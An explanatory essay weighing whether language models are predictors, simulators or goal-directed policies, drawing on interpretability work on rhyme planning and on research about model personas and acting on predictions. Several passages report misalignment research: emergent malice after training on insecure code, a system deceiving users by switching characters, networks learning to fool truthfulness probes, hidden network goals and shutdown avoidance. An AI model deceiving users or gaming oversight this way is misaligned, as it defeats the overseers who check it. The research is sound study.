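His main analogy is with evolution, which shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction. A person doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk can even use that brain to decide never to have children. In the same way, training on next-token prediction can produce a network that answers a math question without consulting a table of which tokens tend to appear near "three".

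The analogy correctly shows that the criterion that selected a system need not be among the system's aims or appear in its reasoning. But Alexander admits that the analogy is slightly off, because it compares evolution, the outer process for humans, with the learning process for AI. The proper counterpart of next-token prediction is the brain's prediction of its own sensory input. He keeps the reproductive version because readers are more likely to accept it. The closer match depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors.

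Evolution also shapes brains less directly than gradient descent shapes networks. Evolution selects genomes, which are too small to specify everything a brain learns, so most of the detail comes from learning during life. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that compute the network's outputs, and in pretraining it does so based on the prediction at every position. A base model given a sum outputs a forecast of the next token, whereas a person doing the same sum isn't reproducing. So "next-token predictor" describes a base model's behavior better than "reproduction machine" describes a person's, though neither phrase explains how the sum gets done.

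The second difference is that a base model's predictions are its output, while the brain's predictions, if predictive coding is right, are internal, and its outputs are speech and movement. Someone who meets a tiger predicts where it will pounce and then jumps somewhere else. Alexander writes that people are predictors on the same levels as AI, but calling a person a predictor is a theory about internal processing, while calling a base model one also describes its output.

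The analogy shows that training on next-token prediction doesn't make a network's reasoning shallow, but it can't show that the reasoning is deep. For evidence of that, Alexander turns to a study of what happens inside Claude when it predicts line breaks.

### Function by history and by present role

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reach a conclusion close to Piper's but defend it with a theory of function. On this theory, what a thing is for depends on what people designed it to do, and this can change.

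If a language model is "just" a next-token predictor because that is how it works underneath, then it is also just a number cruncher, because the prediction is done with linear algebra. One reply is that developers adjusted the numbers in order to predict words, so the model's function is prediction rather than arithmetic. But developers later adjusted the same numbers to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning, its function should now include more than prediction.

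Two household products show when a new use changes a thing's function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds, so its development changed along with its use, and it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company ever changed the main product to lubricate better. They conclude that it is still just a water displacer, however well it lubricates. Chatbots resemble Play-Doh because developers have refined them for their new use.

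By this standard, using a network for a new purpose doesn't change its function unless someone also develops it for that purpose. A base model that answers questions because of its prompt is still a predictor. So is the hospital's network, which was trained only with log loss on old notes, whether the records office uses it to flag typing errors or doctors in the clinic take its output as advice. It would become an adviser only if the hospital trained it to advise.

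Philosophers of biology have long debated accounts of this kind. On the historical view, the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't a function, because it played no part in their selection. The main rival account, from Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), defines a part's function by what it now contributes to some ability of the system that contains it, regardless of its history. On this view, the hospital's network has the function of proofreading in one department and advising in the other, and WD-40 is a lubricant when it keeps a chain moving.

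The historical view easily explains malfunction. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer has failed at what its developers made it to do. The present-role view has more trouble explaining what a part was supposed to do when it doesn't do it, but it easily accounts for new uses and for objects whose history nobody knows. It also allows a great many functions, since even the heart's thump has one when we are explaining how a doctor can make a diagnosis.

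So two people could agree on every fact about the hospital's network and its training but disagree about whether it is an adviser, because they hold different theories of function. Neither theory explains how the network works. Someone can know that a chatbot is for answering questions without knowing whether it compares possible answers by their effects, just as someone can know that a heart is for pumping without knowing how its muscle contracts.

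Grzankowski and colleagues also make an argument about explanation. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives advice on baking. Next-token prediction alone can't explain why the first can name who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg. This is correct, but someone who thinks the models are predictors can easily reply that they learned to predict different text. The example shows that "next-token prediction" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which text the model predicts.

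Grzankowski and colleagues use the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection, to show what a reduction can leave out. Critics of that view reply that genes have to work together in a genome, and that selection depends on organisms living and dying. David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs to the larger units that replicators build. A model produces text one token at a time, but it has learned how tokens depend on each other across a whole passage, and an account of single tokens leaves out this structure.

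They support the comparison with a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning. In a simple learning model, successful responses become more likely, much as successful types become more common in a population, until the learner gives the best response almost every time. This link fits reward training better than pretraining. In the 70/30 corpus, log loss keeps both continuations, while the simple learning model, with a reward for each match, would almost entirely stop producing B.

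Grzankowski and colleagues also explain why the label matters. If AI systems were just next-token predictors, they write, it would be hard to see how such systems could threaten human existence, or how anyone could blame the systems for biased output. This assumes that a predictor must be limited in what it can do, which Yudkowsky denies in his essay on the same subject.

### "Simulator" and "predictor"

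janus's *Simulators* and Yudkowsky's reply to people who think of language models as imitators seem to offer rival names for one thing. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what they claim about the prediction task from what they claim about the network.

*Simulators* describes the training objective as giving the right conditional distribution for the training text. Anyone with such a distribution can run it forward by sampling from it repeatedly. janus compares the distribution to the laws of physics, and the characters in the text to things that obey those laws. The same laws govern a rock and a person, so the person's goals don't belong to the laws. Likewise, a network could continue a story about a schemer without having the schemer's goals.

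The essay's central claim is that GPT is a simulator insofar as it is "inner-aligned", meaning that the network has learned to do what training scored it on. This is a claim about the network, and it could be false. janus points out that many different rules might predict the training text equally well but diverge elsewhere. However, the essay also uses "simulator" for any model trained with a predictive loss on this kind of data. Under that definition, GPT is a simulator whatever it learned, and calling it one only describes how developers trained it.

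One reader interprets sampling from GPT as a simulation in which the text is the state of the world and the network supplies the rule for moving from one state to the next. This doesn't imply that the network predicts by internally simulating the people and events behind the text. On this reading, "simulator" is close to "policy" in its formal sense, since both describe a rule that turns a text into probabilities for its next step.

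janus also rejects the idea that GPT is an agent that wants to predict well. Such an agent might try to make text more predictable, obtain easier prompts, or avoid being shut down. In pretraining, however, the network's outputs are never sampled and never affect what it reads next, so training has no way to reward these strategies. This is a strong argument that pretraining doesn't select for them. It is weaker evidence that the network has no such preferences, because training can produce traits it never selected for.

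*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) is mainly about how hard it is to predict text. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a list on the internet that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The list's writer could choose 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233, but anyone predicting the list sees 3,233 first and has to factor it. With large enough primes, no known method would be fast enough, though the multiplication would still be easy. Similarly, a predictor has to anticipate the experimental result that a scientist wrote down after seeing it. Predicting a text can therefore require more ability than writing it, and the ability required isn't limited to the human level.

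Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. He ends by declaring that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. A later review of the essay objects that its arguments support only the claim that the training task is prediction, which leaves open what the network became.

Another commenter uses an example to show that we may learn little about a network from the difficulty of its training task. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. A policy that wins a third of its games has not learned to do this, because random play wins as often. Log loss similarly has an optimum far beyond any real network, and we can't infer from that optimum which shortcuts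 the network found during training.

| Claim | About | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| janus: pretraining scores the conditional distribution of text | Task | The formula for log loss |
| janus: pretraining doesn't select for control over prompts | Task | The network's outputs never affect its training text |
| janus: GPT is a simulator if inner-aligned | Network | Its behavior beyond the training text |
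| Yudkowsky: predicting text can be harder than writing it | Task | The example of the primes |
| Yudkowsky: GPTs probably don't think as humans do | Network | An inference from the task |
| Yudkowsky: GPTs are predictors | Either | For the task, how it is defined; for the network, more evidence is needed |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests comparing two ways of getting a model to predict the outcome of a news story. One is to ask it directly, and the other is to have it continue a text in which a person reasons step by step about the outcome. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought, which would count against the view that the network first works out what will happen and then uses that to predict the words. The commenter expects each method to work better in some cases. The training task allows both results,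 so finding out which occurs requires running the experiment.

### Two networks with the same outputs

The discussion of Christiano's post also includes a case in which two networks behave almost identically but were trained differently. One commenter had suggested that a fine-tuned model might be "fighting" its users in a way that a conditioned base model would not. Another replied that both kinds of model produce outputs with certain expected effects, and that talk of fighting sounded like magical thinking. The first commenter answered by describing two networks. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward from probes that read its internal activity and estimate whether it is being truthful. The second is trained with log loss to copy the first network's text until their outputs match almost perfectly. The commenter expects the probes to score the first network higher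 for truthfulness, because only its training pushed its internal activity toward whatever the probes reward.

If that is right, the probes are more trustworthy on the copy. The first network may have learned to satisfy them without becoming more truthful, whereas the copy's training did not reward this. Researchers could test this difference, which arises from the training, but it is narrower than the commenter's conclusion that a pure predictor can describe a deceptive agent without itself working against its users. To predict a liar's next sentence well, the copy may have to represent what the liar wants to hide, and log loss would reward that computation too.

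Two networks that agree on every prompt someone has tested may still behave differently on others, and knowing how each was trained could help predict where. If they give exactly the same probabilities after every possible text, no one can tell them apart through conversation, but they can still respond differently to further training.

A network with one input $x$ and two parameters shows how. Let its output be $y = abx$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the output is $6x$, and it is also $6x$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 6$. Now train both versions for one step on a single example, with input 1 and correct output 5. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - 5)^2$, and the step size is 0.01. Since $y - 5 = 1$, the gradient is $b$ for the first parameter and $a$ for the second:

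| Starting parameters | Output before | Parameters after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 1.97 and 2.98 | 5.87 |
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 0.94 and 5.99 | 5.63 |

The two versions behaved identically at first, but they gave different answers after the same further training. A developer who plans to retrain a model has reason to care about such an internal difference, even if users never notice it.

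Suppose the two language models have the same architecture and identical parameters. Their internal activity will match on every text, and they will respond the same way to further training under the same conditions. They differ only in how they were trained, one with rewards and the other with log loss. The word "predictor" is true only of the model trained with log loss if it describes training, but it must be true of both models or neither if it describes internal computation.

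Training history is therefore useful evidence about what a network's parameters compute, which nobody fully understands, but it affects the outputs only through those parameters. On the present-role view, the identical networks have the same function whenever people use them in the same way. The historical view allows their functions to differ, but they might still be the same. The copy's developers trained it to reproduce the first network's text, but they may have chosen that text because its answers were correct. The copy's function could then be to answer correctly, just as a factory's copy of a good can opener is for opening cans.

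Real copies of this sort have been common since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. In a process called distillation, DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these smaller models received only supervised training. The 32-billion-parameter one solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model of the same size, the resulting model solved 47.0 percent.

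Judged by its last stage of training, the distilled model is a predictor of text and the other is a policy trained on reward, but the distilled model is the better problem solver. Reward still explains much of its success, because reward shaped R1, and R1 wrote the text it was trained on. The distilled models differ from R1 in that they are much smaller and DeepSeek discarded many of R1's wrong answers before training them, so their target was closer to R1's accepted answers than to everything R1 would write.

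Other developers have mixed the two methods further. When Alibaba trained the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, also released in 2025, it used a stage of distillation in which the small model writes its own replies. Training then moves the model's probability for each token toward the probability a larger model would give. The small model learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but it is scored on how closely its probabilities match the larger model's, as in prediction. A label based on the training method would have to be both "predictor" and "policy", and it still wouldn't describe how the small model reaches its answers.

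## What the network computes internally

Researchers have to examine the activity inside a network to find out how it reaches its answers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. The model can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. As claims about mechanism, "predictor" and "policy" describe two different computations that the model might be performing with these activations.

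A predicting mechanism estimates what kind of source produced the text and what that source would write next. If $w$ ranges over the possible sources, it computes something like

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_w P(w \mid s)\,P(x \mid s, w).$$

A choosing mechanism represents what would result from each candidate token and favors the tokens with better results. It needs some value $V(o)$ for each outcome $o$, and computes something like

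$$Q(s, x) = \sum_o P(o \mid s, x)\,V(o).$$

In the hospital's network, $w$ could be the doctor who wrote the note, and $o$ could be the patient's recovery. A real network may only approximate either formula, and it could use both mechanisms, perhaps on different prompts.

### Predicting a writer who plans

The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart because many writers plan. Suppose a poet whose first line ends in "grab it" picks the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line, choosing "rabbit" 80 percent of the time and "habit" 20 percent. After "His hunger was", the next word is "like" in 60 percent of the lines that end in "rabbit" and in 10 percent of those that end in "habit". The correct probability for "like" is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If "like" comes next, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.48/0.5, or 96 percent.

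To predict well how this poet will continue an unfamiliar first line, a network has to work out the likely last words before it predicts the words that lead up to them. If the poet picks the funniest ending, the network may also have to estimate how funny each ending would be. Its activations would then represent the possible endings, a ranking of them, and a way to reach the best one, which are the parts of a mechanism for choosing.

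A predicting mechanism takes its ranking of results from the writer it estimates, so the ranking should change when the text suggests a different writer, such as a poet who prefers gloomy endings or one who can't rhyme. A network that chose for itself would keep favoring the same results whoever the writer appeared to be. Finding a plan inside a network therefore isn't enough to identify a choosing mechanism.

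### Estimating the state of a source

The clearest example of a predicting mechanism comes from very small networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings from artificial sources. Each source emits a token every time it moves between hidden states, and an observer sees only the tokens. The networks were trained only to predict the next token, so they count as base models, though none of their training data was human text.

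One source described in the paper repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random binary digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows this is the fixed pair, so the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell which of the two digits was random. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the observer who saw "01", and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 for the one who saw "10".

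The observer's probabilities for the hidden states form a belief state, which the observer updates with Bayes' rule after each token. The belief states after "01" and "10" differ but give the same probabilities for the next token. A network could predict that token correctly without representing the difference, but it would need the difference to predict the token after that.

Shai and colleagues looked for such differences using a source with 36 belief states, many of which agree about the next token. They recovered the belief states from the network's activations by linear regression and measured the distances between the recovered states. The true distances between belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the measured distances, compared with only 31 percent for distances between next-token probabilities. The regression needed activations from all the layers, because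 the last layer no longer has to separate belief states that agree about the next token.

In another source the belief states form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the network's activations. It emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, the regression no longer recovered it.

These networks estimate the state of their source, as a predicting mechanism should. But the sources have no goals, and training never rewarded a network for the effects of its outputs, so a choosing mechanism would have been of little use. The result doesn't show what develops in a network that reads people's plans or is trained on rewards. Regression can also recover information that a network never uses. Researchers studying larger models have therefore also altered activations and observed how the output changes.

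### Breaking lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model from Anthropic, internally computes the line breaks that Alexander cites, using text with lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to count the characters so far, infer the limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which doesn't directly give any of these lengths. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku gave a high probability to line breaks in the right places.

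"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. It analyzes the model's activations in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to accompany a recognizable property of the text. Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last line break, each over its own range of counts. Together they traced a curve that lay mostly within six dimensions. Certain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, compared this count with the width of earlier lines and responded as the current line approached that width.

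In one passage with a limit of 50 characters per line, the current line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit because it needs ten characters with its space and period. A feature for writing "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit both fed into a third feature, which raised the probability of a line break and lowered that of "aluminum". Replacing the activity that encoded the character count with its average for other counts changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing that activity had a large effect only where the next token should have been a line break.

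A good predictor of wrapped text has to check whether the next word fits on the line, because whoever wrapped the text did the same. The network's computation still looks much like a choice, since it represents a candidate word, determines that the word would overrun the margin, and outputs something else. The limit, however, comes from the document and changes with it. Line breaks are common in pretraining text, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny pretrained models can predict them given enough context. Haiku's post-training therefore isn't needed to explain the ability, although the researchers traced the mechanism only in Haiku.

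### Planning a rhyme

An earlier study of the same model found that its computation extends further ahead in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to build a substitute for Haiku that approximately reproduces its activity. They traced which features in the substitute influenced a given word, then tested the result by altering activity in Haiku itself.

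Researchers asked the language model Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of "like" in the middle of the line, which led toward the planned ending.

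When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and reworded the rest to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make it end with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a feature found in another poem. This change worked only when made at the line-break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

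"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. The substitute model may have missed some plans, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. Across all the prompts the researchers tried, their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter. The experiments establish that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but they can't show whether it acquired this ability in pretraining or post-training.

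Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) answered that question with open models in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of every network but one. Their method, called steering, is much simpler than building a substitute model. To move a couplet from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with each word, then subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token while the model processed a new first line.

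After a first line ending in "reddish brick", the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favored "enduring sun and rain". The steered line first differs from the unsteered one at "sun", two words before its rhyme.

To test whether the middle of a line leads up to its ending, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. Nothing in the remaining text indicated that a rhyme was due, but every model still produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the model had written the line under steering, it tended to supply a word from the new rhyme family instead.

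Steering also changed answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering from "eye" toward "heart" at the question mark made "an" less common and "a" more common in the answer. The article comes before the noun, so the planned noun was already affecting the model's choice of article.

Base models plan in this way, so log loss alone can produce such planning, and the presence of a plan doesn't distinguish a mechanism that chooses from one that predicts. Planning was stronger in the tuned versions, but this doesn't distinguish the two either, because tuned models also rhymed better, and the measures of planning rose with rhyming ability across models. The same ambiguity applies to Li and colleagues' probes, which identified upcoming tokens better in a tuned model than in its base model.

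### Preparing for later tokens

A network trained to predict one token at a time can still learn to plan, because its later predictions draw on earlier activations. When a later prediction is wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computation. But no token gains probability in pretraining for making later tokens better, so the network can learn to prepare information for later tokens without learning which tokens would have good consequences.

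In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to measure how much of this preparation happens. They contrast two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. Under the first, pre-caching, the network computes something because it may help later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. Under the second, breadcrumbs, the network computes whatever helps most with the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later as well.

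They tested these explanations with myopic training, which blocks the gradient from later errors to earlier activations. A myopic network can still use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. If ordinary training gives a lower loss, the difference measures pre-caching.

The researchers first built a task in which it helps to compute things in advance. A small network reads a series of random numbers and usually just has to repeat the current one. Occasionally it must add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a network with two layers, but it can compute each sine as the number arrives and keep the result. Even when the sum was required only one time in a hundred, so that about 90 percent of the sines would never be needed, the ordinary network learned to compute them in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with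 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answers zero.

On natural language, the difference was much smaller. The researchers trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on 4.6 million short passages. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, while a network that couldn't use earlier activations had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier activations was therefore available without pre-caching. The myopic network was slightly better at the start of a passage, where there were few earlier activations to use.

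In a further test on Pythia base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as model size increased, and it was no longer negligible in the largest model. Even that model is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to how much a large model pre-caches.

The task matters as well as the network's size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information about later tokens a network's activations contain before it starts to write. On text from an artificial grammar, the activations contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, where the right first step depends on where the path leads, they contained a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead. This was true both of networks trained to predict only the next token and of those trained to predict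 several at once.

All of these networks learned by prediction alone, so their preparation for later tokens isn't evidence of a choosing mechanism.

### Features before and after post-training

If post-training adds a mechanism for choosing, comparing a network's features before and after post-training might reveal it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews several such comparisons, many of which use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns to break activations down into features. An autoencoder fitted to a base model typically works well on the post-trained version too, which suggests that most features still represent similar things.

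Some features are new, but they made up less than 1 percent of the total in 2025 work by Minder and colleagues. They often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

Features for character traits also carry over. In 2025, Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of chat models that has the assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters of that kind. Also in 2025, Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after narrow training on bad behavior. The feature that most strongly controlled the malice was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

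One would expect this continuity if a post-trained network still predicts characters. However, it is also consistent with the possibility, raised by Hubinger and colleagues, that training repurposes the machinery that the network used to predict people with goals. The network would then keep the same features and use them to choose its own outputs.

The low percentage of new features isn't decisive either, because a small part of a network can have a large effect. Maar and colleagues analyzed four couplets in the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and found that two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make inheritance look more common than it is.

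### A predicted character or a network with its own aims

Marks and colleagues propose that in pretraining a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then refines its model of one character, the Assistant. In their account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves. A language model with no goals could produce goal-directed replies because the character it predicts has goals.

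The account explains an otherwise puzzling result. A model trained to insert security flaws into code may go on to express a desire to harm people, but it doesn't if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but it implies a different writer, because someone who secretly plants flaws is probably malicious, while someone who supplies them on request is following instructions.

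Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. They describe a range of views about where a chatbot's goals come from, three of which differ most clearly about mechanism. In the third view, an alien creature called the "shoggoth" wears the Assistant as a mask.

| View | Source of the goals | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The simulated character alone | The goals change whenever the text implies a different character, and no other goal persists |
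| Router | A simple rule for selecting characters | The replies serve an end that none of the characters has, and the character switches when that end requires it |
| Shoggoth | The network itself | The same goal shapes text about unrelated characters, and persists when researchers suppress the Assistant's features |

An example in the paper's appendix illustrates the router view. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive the user even though no character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer. Researchers could distinguish the two cases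 by checking whether the features for Alice or Bob are active when the network denies knowing.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the Assistant explains most of a chatbot's behavior. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit conversations with a helpful assistant. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behavior without an existing character to adapt. Networks that started with random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without human games to imitate. Longer post-training gives language models more opportunity to develop this way, though Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account predicted behavior less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

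Some observations fit the operating system view. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it continues the text as if the request came from a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. We might expect a network with strong goals of its own to pursue them here too.

A coin-flip test suggests the opposite. In one version, the user tells the model to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops in the user's turn, just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The researchers ran 50 versions with different tasks and swapped which task went with heads. The model usually gave a higher probability to the result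 that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about 50 percent.

The user is reporting a coin flip, so a pure predictor of the user's text has no reason to favor the Assistant's preferred task. Marks and colleagues take the network's bias toward that task as evidence against the strictest version of the operating system view, in which a post-trained model remains purely a predictor. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues also see several less extreme explanations. The Assistant's traits might carry over into other text the network writes, or the network might have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

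Researchers could narrow down these explanations by repeating the coin flips while suppressing the features that represent the Assistant. If the Assistant's traits are leaking, the probabilities should return to about 50 percent. If the bias remains, its source is probably elsewhere in the network, provided the researchers have found all the relevant features. They could then move the coin flip into a story that has no Assistant and whose characters have the opposite preferences. The network should favor the other result if it predicts that events will go the main character's way, but still favor the dice if it has preferences of its own.

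## Choosing actions from predictions

A language model's probabilities have no effect until a person or a program uses them. Suppose a company trains a network on recordings of its engineers' terminal sessions, which contain the commands they typed and the computer's responses. At one point in a common task, the network assigns a 3 percent probability to a command that deletes a folder. An auditor can run the network over finished sessions and investigate the commands that had low probabilities. A manager can use it to forecast whether a software test will pass. A program can also sample a command from the network and execute it, deleting the folder in about 3 percent of runs.

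As with the hospital's network, the parameters are the same in every use, and the network serves as a policy whenever people or software carry out its samples. Chatbots and coding assistants work this way when people follow their advice, when a computer runs their code, or when they write tool calls, which are messages that make other software do something such as search the web or send an email.

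### Turning observations into behavior

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, thinks this step from prediction to action is stranger than it looks. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the network observes during pretraining that the next letter is "a", the update makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context.

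People don't learn this way. Someone who listens to a speaker learns to predict sounds, but speaking requires motor commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to convert predicted sounds into those commands. Byrnes thinks people imitate each other only because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. You may try skateboarding because someone you admire does it, or be put off it because someone you despise does. A base model can continue either person's text without any such motive.

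Byrnes infers that when a current model does something skillful, 99 percent of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters might write the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. This might rise to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RLHF and 30 percent after training on verifiable rewards. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. But its share is that large mostly because it rules out gibberish, and a user would care more about the last step, from 1 percent to 30.

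He also cautions that a network may generalize in ways that people wouldn't, and that imitating its training text isn't quite the same as imitating people, because the text includes fiction and data dumps. The 99 percent figure might also stop being a good guide if developers greatly expand training on verifiable rewards.

### Conditioning and intervening

Even a perfect imitation can fail if the people who produced the text knew something the model can't see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert who can tell whether a stock's price is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. Rises and falls are equally common. A model learns from records of the trades and their results, but the records omit the information the expert used to predict the price.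 The model correctly learns that the expert buys half the time and that a profit follows every trade.

Now a program samples from the model and places the trades. The model picks "buy" at random, so the price is as likely to fall as to rise, and half the trades lose money. But every purchase in the training records made a profit, so once "buy" is in its input, the model predicts a profit with certainty. It treats its own random purchase as evidence that the price will rise.

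Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this kind of mistake through the difference between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on an action means observing that it happened and inferring what probably led to it. Intervening means setting the action oneself, independently of its usual causes, so that it carries no information about those causes. An intervention that sets the action to $a$ is written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. If $\theta$ is the direction in which the price is about to move, the two calculations for the trader are

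$$P(\text{profit}\mid\text{buy}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid\text{buy})\,P(\text{profit}\mid\theta,\text{buy}) = 1\times 1 + 0\times 0 = 1,$$

$$P(\text{profit}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{buy})) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\text{profit}\mid\theta,\text{buy}) = \tfrac12\times 1 + \tfrac12\times 0 = \tfrac12.$$

A model trained with log loss on the expert's records learns the first number, which is right for the expert's trades but wrong for the model's own. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error an auto-suggestive delusion.

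The two numbers are equal if the model has the same information as the expert, because $\theta$ is then known and the purchase provides no further evidence about it. In many tasks, the observations reveal enough about the hidden facts for the error to be small.

The right calculation also depends on what causes what. Suppose instead that the trader is large enough that buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Buying then leads to a rise, whoever decides to buy. The records of trades and profits could be the same in both cases, so a model can't determine from them alone what would happen if it did the trading.

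### Evidence that builds up

Each action in a series can add more false evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that paid out 75 percent of the time and four that paid out 25 percent of the time. An expert who knew which machine was best played it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The researchers then used a model of this expert to choose machines for 20 rounds, without specifying which machine was best.

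Suppose the model first plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 isn't the best, but the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. A model that conditions on its own choice uses both facts, which doubles the odds of machine 3 against each of the others. Its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20 percent to 33 percent despite the loss. A model that treats its choice as an intervention uses only the loss, and its probability falls to about 8 percent.

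Ortega and colleagues show three runs with each method. The conditioning model settled on the best machine in only one run. In another, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. The model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. This method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using good ones. At each step, the model draws a guess about the best machine from its current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that guess were right.

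### A guessed author

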